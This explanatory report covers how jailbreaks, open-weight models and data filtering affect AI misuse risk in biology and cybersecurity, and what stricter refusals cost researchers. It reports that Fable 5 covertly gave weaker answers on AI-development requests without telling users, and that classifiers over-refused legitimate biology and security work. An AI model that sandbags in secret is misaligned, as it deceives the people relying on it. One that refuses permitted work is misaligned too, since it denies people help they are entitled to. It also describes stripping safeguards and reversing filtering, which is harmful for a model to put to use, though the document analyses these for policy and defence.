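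Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the jailbreak tax in their safety cases. Anthropic had relied on it to some extent in 2025, expecting weaker answers to reduce the risk further on days when a public jailbreak was available. Developers can instead measure how much a jailbreak weakens a model's answers, as Clymer and colleagues propose.

### Agents, dangerous questions and a trial with a real jailbreak

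These results come from one company's models and from harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume rather than show that the small losses carry over to harmful questions. The loss was larger when they gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to search, use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score on these tasks by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the question sets.

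They call this result preliminary because they adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and a skilled attacker might adapt them better. Even AISI's attack did much worse here, which they attribute to a poor fit with the task rather than a loss of ability. But the jailbreaks meant to hide the agent's work hid only part of it, so a live monitor would have flagged many of the runs. For now, an attacker probably loses more by handing a whole project to a jailbroken agent than by asking it questions.

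In its public challenge of February 2025, Anthropic scored answers to eight dangerous questions by how many details they shared with an unguarded model's usual answers. The jailbroken answers that passed contained about 70% as many of these details as the unguarded model's answers. The gap overstates how much jailbreaking degrades answers, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

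Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak helped people plan how to obtain an infectious virus. It gave 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The people using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both other groups, while those with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet.

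In this trial the jailbreak removed most of the model's value, even though participants did not have to find it themselves. But eight people per group is too few to detect a modest benefit, and early technical problems disrupted the jailbreak group, which got an extra day to compensate. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would reduce the model's usefulness as much. AISI's later attack supports this warning because it barely reduces accuracy.

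### A laboratory trial with novices

A jailbreak that doesn't degrade the model's abilities gives the attacker everything the model can offer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest laboratory trial so far of how much that helps a novice. It randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that mimic the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless research virus.

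The main test was whether people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

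Other results point to a modest benefit. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

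Righetti, who also worked on this trial, assumed in his risk model that AI made science graduates 11 times as likely to succeed. With the trial's figure of 1.4 times instead, the yearly epidemic risk from them would rise from 0.03% to about 0.04%, or to 0.08% if the help also doubled the number of people who try. On these figures, a complete failure of refusals in mid-2025 would have added little risk from novices, so even perfect refusals would have prevented little.

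The trial could mislead in either direction. The work was easier than a real project because the laboratory came with equipment and materials, the tasks were separate, and nobody had to obtain suspicious supplies or avoid attention. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and eight weeks is a short time to learn laboratory work. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

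The results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. Before the trial ended, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Experts in the institute's earlier study had underestimated AI's progress on a written test, but forecasters in this one overestimated how much AI would help with lab work.

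After learning the results, the 65 forecasters who replied to a second survey lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. A small change is reasonable, because the trial tested novices, while most of the risk without AI in Righetti's model comes from trained biologists. The forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

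### Telling good answers from bad

Brent and McKelvey think developers overrate hands-on skill as a barrier. The trial offers some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Assembling DNA was much harder. The AI models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

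Hong and colleagues suggest that expertise explains much of this gap between what models know and what novices achieve. An expert notices a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, while a novice may follow it for days. Skilled jailbreakers depend on outside judgement too. In Anthropic's challenge, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader to get an acceptable answer to the sixth question. A real attacker would not have that feedback.

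A simple calculation shows how this interacts with the jailbreak tax. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers, each answer is right with probability *a*, and the user recognises a share *s* of the wrong ones and asks again. The answer they finally accept is right with probability

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*))

and raising this to the 20th power gives the chance that all 20 are right. The next table starts from an invented accuracy of 90% and applies the losses that Zhu and colleagues measured on Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, for AISI's attack and for the average jailbreak.

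| Share of wrong answers the user recognises | No loss | 2% loss | 7.7% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| Half | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| Nine tenths | 80% | 77% | 67% |

A novice who recognises no errors has little chance of success even with an unguarded model, and an average jailbreak cuts that chance by about four fifths. Someone who recognises nine errors in ten loses only about a sixth of their chance. The jailbreak tax therefore protects best against the people who were least likely to succeed. The calculation understates novices' chances, because a failed experiment also reveals mistakes and not every wrong answer ruins a project. It overstates experts' chances by assuming that a model asked again won't repeat the same error.

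More accurate models weaken this protection. If each answer were right 99% of the time, a user who checked nothing would get all 20 right 82% of the time. On written tasks, novices may already do best by trusting the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 people with little or no biology experience worked on difficult questions and computer exercises, some for as long as 13 hours. AI access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. But the models alone often outscored the novices using them, and people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

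About 83% of the people with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. When they said they were completely sure, they were right only about 45% of the time. This suggests that novices gain little by checking a model's answers, and may make them less accurate once the model is right more often than they are.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that convincing but wrong answers would often deter misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while a wrong answer wastes the user's time. This is plausible because novices check answers poorly, but the study compared people with and without AI, so it did not test misleading answers against refusals. The tactic would also work poorly on experts and would mislead honest researchers whom the system mistook for attackers.

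The written tasks did not test whether people could carry out the work. In a laboratory, someone may mishandle the cells, and a model can't correct a mistake it isn't shown. In the laboratory trial, two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These obstacles may shrink as people get used to showing models their work and as specialised biology systems make fewer errors in sequences and instructions.

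No comparable laboratory trial seems to have tested 2026 models or people with training in biology. The lack of trials with trained people may matter more, because a trained biologist can already do most of the checking and bench work that the novices struggled with. An answer that is 8% less reliable is still useful to an attacker with that training.

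## Open-weight models as the attacker's alternative

A trained biologist who wants an AI system's help with an attack may not need to jailbreak anything. Several developers, including the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, publish the parameters, or weights, of capable models. If Claude or ChatGPT refuses a request, the attacker can download one of these models, remove its refusals and ask the same question in private. If the downloaded model gives much the same help, even perfect refusals on the closed model only move the attacker to another model.

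Criminologists would call this displacement. It is an easy kind because the attacker keeps the same plan and only has to learn to run different software. The objection holds only if an open model can give similar help, its safeguards can be removed cheaply, and attackers are willing to switch. The evidence is strongest for the second condition.

### Why safeguards do not survive a download

Anthropic can run classifiers, search logs and ban accounts because Claude runs on computers the company controls. Someone running a downloaded model can leave out any classifier, and the developer has no logs to search or account to ban. In autumn 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out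 that Anthropic could find them partly because its models run on a closed system. If they had used a downloaded model, its developer would probably never have known.

Patching does not work either. A company can release a corrected version of published weights, but it cannot change the copies people already have, and an attacker has no reason to update.

Refusal training is the one safeguard that stays with a downloaded model, because it is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, describes a study in which her team tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, notes that people without the skill to do this can download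 a copy whose safeguards somebody else has already removed.

A jailbreak on a closed model works only until the developer patches it, but a stripped copy of an open model works for good.

Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them, and that company could check its customers, keep logs and add classifiers. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works to stop terrorists exploiting technology, wants safeguards of this sort where models are distributed, and says it is not arguing for a ban on open models. These checks would reach people who use a host for convenience, but would miss anyone who has their own hardware or uses a host that does not apply them.

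### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months in general ability. The gap can differ for specific dangerous abilities. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

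AISI gives an open model a set of tasks, finds the closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. One set has 70 short security exercises, ranging from beginner to expert level. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) made a similar comparison using its own broader tests.

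| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking exercises | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking exercises | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Overall ability (American tests) | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |

AISI trusts the exercises more than the simulated attack because it has few simulations, and a model that stalls halfway through one may lack persistence rather than hacking skill. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune them for the tests. It also warns against applying its cyber figures to other subjects, so the gap in biology could be longer or shorter than four months.

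Such a gap can also change suddenly. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models lagged by the same amount as before, they would match those two between August and November 2026, but AISI said its results did not predict whether they would.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had just launched. CAISI (2026) reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the leading American models. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven. On 41 tasks to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser,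 the strongest closed models gained the most serious kind of control 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete such an attack but not how often it would. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed.

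In these tests the agencies switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An attacker has to work within those safeguards or use a jailbreak, so the practical gap between a closed model with safeguards and an open model with its safeguards removed is smaller than the measured gap. Zhu and colleagues found that, after an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at its highest setting did roughly as well on biology questions as an ordinary Opus 4.5, released about three months earlier. That three-month loss is close to the four months an attacker loses by using an open model, which needs no jailbreak and leaves no trace with the developer. An attacker with the best jailbreak, which barely reduces accuracy, still does better with the closed model.

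### What open models refuse as released

An attacker may not even have to strip the safeguards from an open model. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays these results from TechCrunch, adds that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both areas. Since the hacking benchmark on Opus 4.7 was incomplete, the hacking comparison with that model probably relies on other evidence.

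CAISI's own results for GLM-5.2 are less stark. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. It also seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, although CAISI stresses that anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist prompts. The Kimi K3 assessment found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's exercises but complied after being asked a few more times.

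Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, launched at the United Nations on 1 July 2026, covers ordinary terrorism as well as mass-casualty weapons. Its pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they warned the user that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. About a third of all answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. Models complied 17% of the time when a request had an openly harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the same request had a research purpose.

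In the pilot, Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest models, and MiniMax, from China, came close behind, so the results do not support a simple contrast between safe closed models and unsafe open ones. That contrast appeared after tampering, when two publicly available versions stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Each request was a single question, so the pilot probably understates what a persistent user could get. It tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the organisation has catalogued, and few of its questions bear on whether a novice could cause a pandemic.

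A developer of open models can make default refusals about as strong as a closed developer's, but they only protect against people who would not look for a copy of the model with the refusals removed.

### What refusals on closed models still prevent

The usual reply to the objection is that new uplift tends to appear first in closed models. The most capable models AISI has tested for hacking have always been closed, so when a new ability first lets novices do something dangerous, open models will probably offer no substitute for some months, which is when refusals matter most.

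On this reply, refusals on closed models only delay attackers, and how much the delay helps depends on what other people do with it. AISI regards it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A few months help a lot in cybersecurity, where a company can repair a flaw in an afternoon once somebody has found it. They help less in biology, where the American rule on DNA screening takes almost a year to come fully into effect, and vaccine stockpiles and disease surveillance take longer to build.

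Some developers of open models have begun delaying releases to allow a little time for preparation. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it would withhold the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai did this work with vetted security partners and then released the weights. Two weeks would let the partners repair some of their own software, but the strengthened safeguards could still be removed after release.

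Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in their response. They had tried closed models, but the safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks supporters overstate the benefit, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. He may be right about hospitals, but the large software companies that fix flaws on their behalf move much faster.

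The other reply is that large open models are awkward to run. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill about ten times the memory of a well-equipped laptop, so most people would have to rent computers or use a hosting company. Someone who is briefly angry and types a question into ChatGPT will seldom go to that trouble after a refusal. The hundreds of people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons were using the most familiar chatbot, and most of them had probably never heard of GLM-5.2.

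Money is a much smaller obstacle. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Setting up a downloaded model might take a technically competent person a day, which would deter few people whose project takes a month if Righetti's pattern holds. Having to run the model therefore adds friction mainly for casual users, and a service that hosted a model stripped of its safeguards for anyone with an account would remove most of that friction.

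Guerra of RAND similarly thinks model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. She therefore also wants obstacles at every later stage of an attack.

### What a four-month delay is worth

The value of the delay is easy to work out once somebody supplies a figure for the risk. Suppose a new generation of AI models would add 1% a year to the chance of a catastrophe if nobody guarded them. Suppose also that the closed models come first, that their safeguards stop all misuse, and that an open model with the same ability arrives after *L* months, at which point every attacker switches to it. The safeguards then avert

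1% × *L*/12

of risk. With a four-month gap, that is about 0.33 percentage points. From then on, they avert nothing more from that generation of models, however strong they are.

| Delay before an open model catches up | Risk averted by perfect safeguards | Risk averted by safeguards that stop 54% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |
| 4 months | 0.33 points | 0.18 points |
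| 7 months | 0.58 points | 0.32 points |
| 10 months | 0.83 points | 0.45 points |

The last column uses the reduction from the invented example of three groups of attackers. Leaky safeguards over a seven-month gap avert about as much as perfect ones over four months, so lengthening the gap can be as valuable as a large improvement in robustness.

A third of a percentage point may matter a great deal. In Righetti's central estimates, an unguarded AI system that greatly helps novices adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so four months of perfect protection would prevent about 4,000. He assumes far more help than novices got in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, and both figures shrink in proportion if the help is smaller.

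Safeguards reduce the risk from each new generation only temporarily, and the risk from earlier generations remains. If a new generation arrives every year and each adds one percentage point of risk, the unguarded risk is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 3% in the third. The safeguards avert 0.33 points each year, which is a third of the risk in the first year but only a ninth in the third, because by then attackers can get the two older generations' help from open models. Safeguards on closed models cannot reduce the risk from those older generations, which requires defences such as DNA screening or software repairs.

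The delay looks more useful with such defences. If defenders need a year to make a new ability harmless, a four-month delay removes a third of the period in which attackers could use it, and if they need only four months, the delay removes the whole period.

The calculation overstates the benefit of safeguards by counting every attempt not made during the four months as prevented. A patient group can wait for the open model, so the delay only postpones its attack unless the group breaks up, loses interest or gets caught in the meantime. But the calculation also understates the benefit by assuming that every attacker switches to the open model the day it appears. Casual users and many novices would not, so refusals on the familiar chatbots continue to work on them long after the gap has closed.

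### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Open-weight developers could instead try to keep models from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data, so that attackers have nothing to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters by removing text on biology that could be used for weapons. The filtered models scored near chance on questions about biological threats and kept their general abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the filtered subject. AISI, which took part in the research, reported that filtering was over ten times more effective against such retraining than defences added after training.

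A defence that outperforms weaker ones can still be cheap to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, discussed below, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data and the skill to use it could reverse the filtering on those 6.9-billion-parameter models for less than $100 at current prices. Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone gives them, for instance through a search tool, and *The Open-Weight Problem* notes that no defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied information.

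Filtering is especially common for specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish their weights, and some have cited filtering as a reason this is safe, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). In the accompanying study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

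Filtering selectively weakened the models' predictions about viral proteins. One test compared the models' rankings of mutations by predicted effect with laboratory results, where a score of 1 meant a perfect match. From the smallest to the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. Both kinds of model improved equally on other proteins. Filtering therefore weakened viral predictions more in larger models, which is encouraging for their developers.

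Then Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, and the models recovered almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one high-end chip, or under $80. Making a model about 4.6 times larger multiplied the computation needed for recovery by roughly three to six. If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a protein model with 100 billion parameters would cost about $1,600 to $2,600, which would hinder hobbyists but hardly anyone else. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested.

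These results measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, and nobody has worked out how such scores relate to danger. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and left out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is mostly public for proteins. They conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. One result that favours controlling data is that when they removed only some virus families, the models got worse mostly on those families. A model therefore seems to need examples from a family to predict its proteins well.

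AI assistants are making the retraining easier. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to undo part of the filtering on Evo 2, an open genetic model. It took a weekend and about $760. The retrained model clearly improved on the virus sequences it had learned from, but its improvement on new ones was not statistically significant. The three researchers considered the risk from this experiment low because other public models already did better on the relevant tasks. They also had training code that earlier researchers lacked.

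Claude Code never refused. If closed coding agents did refuse to help people remove safeguards from biological models, open models would also be somewhat harder to misuse, at least until an open coding agent could do the job as well. Refusals would similarly help protect biological tools that developers withhold altogether, if coding agents could otherwise recreate them from published papers. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can do this, and AISI expects them to get better at it.

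Righetti and colleagues recommend that developers verify who uses powerful biological models, that governments restrict new datasets on dangerous viruses, and that DNA screening become mandatory. They also report that fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases had undergone the safety tests that more than 100 researchers had publicly endorsed. Testing before release is the cheapest of these measures and the last chance to act before the weights become public.

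A newer method might avoid the choice between releasing everything and withholding everything. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic trained language models to keep some dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which a developer can remove before publishing the weights. The developer could give the complete model to vetted scientists and the reduced one to everybody else. AE Studio (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who called such methods promising and wrote that testing should decide whether open models pose an increased risk. The company claims in its press release that the knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. The filtered protein models recovered for under $80, so this claim means little unless we know how much data and computing the simulated attackers had.

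## What stricter refusals cost scientists and security workers

Scientists and security workers ask AI systems many of the questions an attacker would ask, so they lose the most when a developer tightens its refusals. Researchers call the blocking of legitimate requests "over-refusal." If every gain in safety increases over-refusal, developers will probably stop well short of the near-perfect robustness that some people demand.

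### Why rare dangers cause many false blocks

A classifier gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks and blocks those above a threshold that the developer sets. Harmful requests usually score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap. A vaccine researcher's blunt question may score higher than a careful attacker's. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more attackers but also blocks more researchers.

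Because harmful requests are rare, most blocked requests come from honest users. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier blocks every harmful request but also 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, it blocks 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. The false blocks are also concentrated in certain subjects. If one request in 100 is about biology and all the false blocks fall on those, the classifier stops 10% of harmless biology questions while most other users never notice.

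Real classifiers also miss some harmful requests. The next table is also invented. It assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve, with averages four standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). The last column is for a better classifier, with averages five standard deviations apart.

| Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | False blocks per true block | Harmful requests missed by a better classifier |
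|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 39% | 16 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 120 | 3% |
| 1% | 5% | 1,050 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 10,000 | 0.01% |

As refusals get stricter, they block more legitimate requests for each extra harmful one they catch. Raising the false-block rate from 0.1% to 1% adds about 6,700 false blocks per extra harmful request caught, and raising it from 1% to 10% adds about 205,000. If a false block wastes five minutes, that last step takes more than eight years of full-time work to stop one more request. This might be worthwhile if the request came from someone who could build a weapon, but most harmful requests don't. Improving the classifier burdens users far less. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, the better one misses 3% of harmful requests instead of 18%, without blocking honest users more often.

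The table assumes that attackers don't disguise their requests. If a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score by one standard deviation, the ordinary classifier misses 54% of such requests in the 0.1% row, but only 4% in the 10% row. A wide safety margin therefore catches many disguised requests, but it also blocks honest users whose questions fall within it.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic made an extreme version of this choice when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said that refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In the company's tests, the classifier retrained in August diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

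Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve good or bad ends. Its announcement gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether safety fell. If it did not fall much, most of the blocking at launch resulted from releasing the model early.

The August update mainly helped people with questions about symptoms, test results and coursework, and gave doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. It did not help professional researchers, because Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. In these fields, the dangerous step is often part of the beneficial work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against.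 The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

### What BioTIER measures

SecureBio has tested for both kinds of error across the industry. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists with PhDs write 542 prompts by hand and sorted the prompts into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
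|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

The study ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. If a developer's filter did not block the request, three other AI models voted on whether the answer contained what the prompt had asked for.

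Models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the prompts in the two dangerous sets. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1%. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The exceptions were mainly the strictest Claude models, and Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, at 76.3%.

That figure exaggerates the cost to people with ordinary biology questions. Marshall and colleagues deliberately drew 10 of the 24 harmless themes from subjects next to dangerous ones, such as virology and the history and basics of bioweapons, and the wrong refusals clustered there. But the figure understates the cost to professionals, because refusing any of the 149 dual-use research prompts is scored as correct, even though Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to get those answers. A virologist who gets no help with routine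 laboratory methods is therefore not counted as a case of over-refusal.

The four strictest models also had a large gap in one theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that these models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. A wide safety margin around the subjects a developer has thought of doesn't cover a subject it has overlooked.

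The benchmark BioTIER does not test jailbreaks, so a model that refuses 95% of BioTIER's prompts could still fail against a published attack. It also leaves out long conversations and languages other than English, and does not check whether answers are correct or useful. Its scores can go out of date within weeks. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, the refusal rates of three had changed by 12 to 28 percentage points.

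### Drawing a line through security work

Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity request show how a developer divides a field in which attackers and defenders use the same techniques.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins), writing exploits, testing industrial control systems | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known professionals |
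| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, log analysis, incident response | Meant to allow, but sometimes block |

The line between the top two categories depends on how much a technique helps attackers compared with defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, including evasion of security software, but bans them because they appear so often in real attacks.

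A penetration tester differs from an attacker in having the network owner's permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify that permission, so Anthropic blocks the whole high-risk category by default.

Anthropic treats the search for software flaws differently. Fable 5 may look for flaws that other widely available models can find, but its classifiers aim to block searches for flaws that only Fable 5 could find. This follows the uplift principle, but it withholds the model's help where defenders would gain most from it. Anthropic must also keep checking what rival models can do, because a flaw that was off limits in June may be acceptable by October if other models can find it by then.

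Safeguards also flag some benign work by mistake. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, but closed models mistook this kind of work at Hugging Face for an attack. The classifier that Anthropic added after the government order of June 2026 flags more harmless coding requests than the one it replaced.

### Complaints and measured costs

Many people have complained about Fable 5's restrictions, but nobody seems to have measured how much work they lost. Most available figures count blocks. The 85% cut in biology diversions, for example, could mean that one scientist went from 20 diversions a day to three, or that another went from one a month to almost none.

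At launch, Fable 5 also gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI models without telling the user, and this drew the loudest complaints. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the loss of access for his work "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, joked that the model would refuse to help with cancer and play dumb about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, so the anger probably had more to do with secrecy and competition than with the number of people affected. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

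Two security companies have described the problem in posts announcing their acceptance into Anthropic's special access scheme. Reclaim Security welcomed the scheme because its researchers could work "without fighting default safeguards", and Escape said that the offensive tools blocked by default are its whole business. Both have first-hand experience, but the posts were promotional, and neither company said how many hours or contracts it had lost to blocking.

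Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives a better idea of what outside scientists may have missed. It describes results in early drug development that the company got by combining its Mythos and Opus models. At the time, Anthropic's most capable model blocked such tasks for customers, who had Opus 5 instead. Comparing these results with those from Opus 5 alone would show how much the better model added.

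Some scientists got around Anthropic's biology safeguards, which is another sign that the blocks hindered their work, since people rarely take that trouble for something they can easily do without. But this also doesn't show how much the blocks hindered them. A researcher could measure that by giving some scientists a guarded model and others an unguarded one, then comparing the time they take and the quality of their work. Marshall and colleagues list the burden on legitimate users among the questions they still have to study.

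### Checking who is asking

Verified access lets a developer keep strict refusals for the public and loosen them for professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. The company offers a similar scheme for life scientists and makes its strongest model for both fields available to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

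| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | User limit | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None set |

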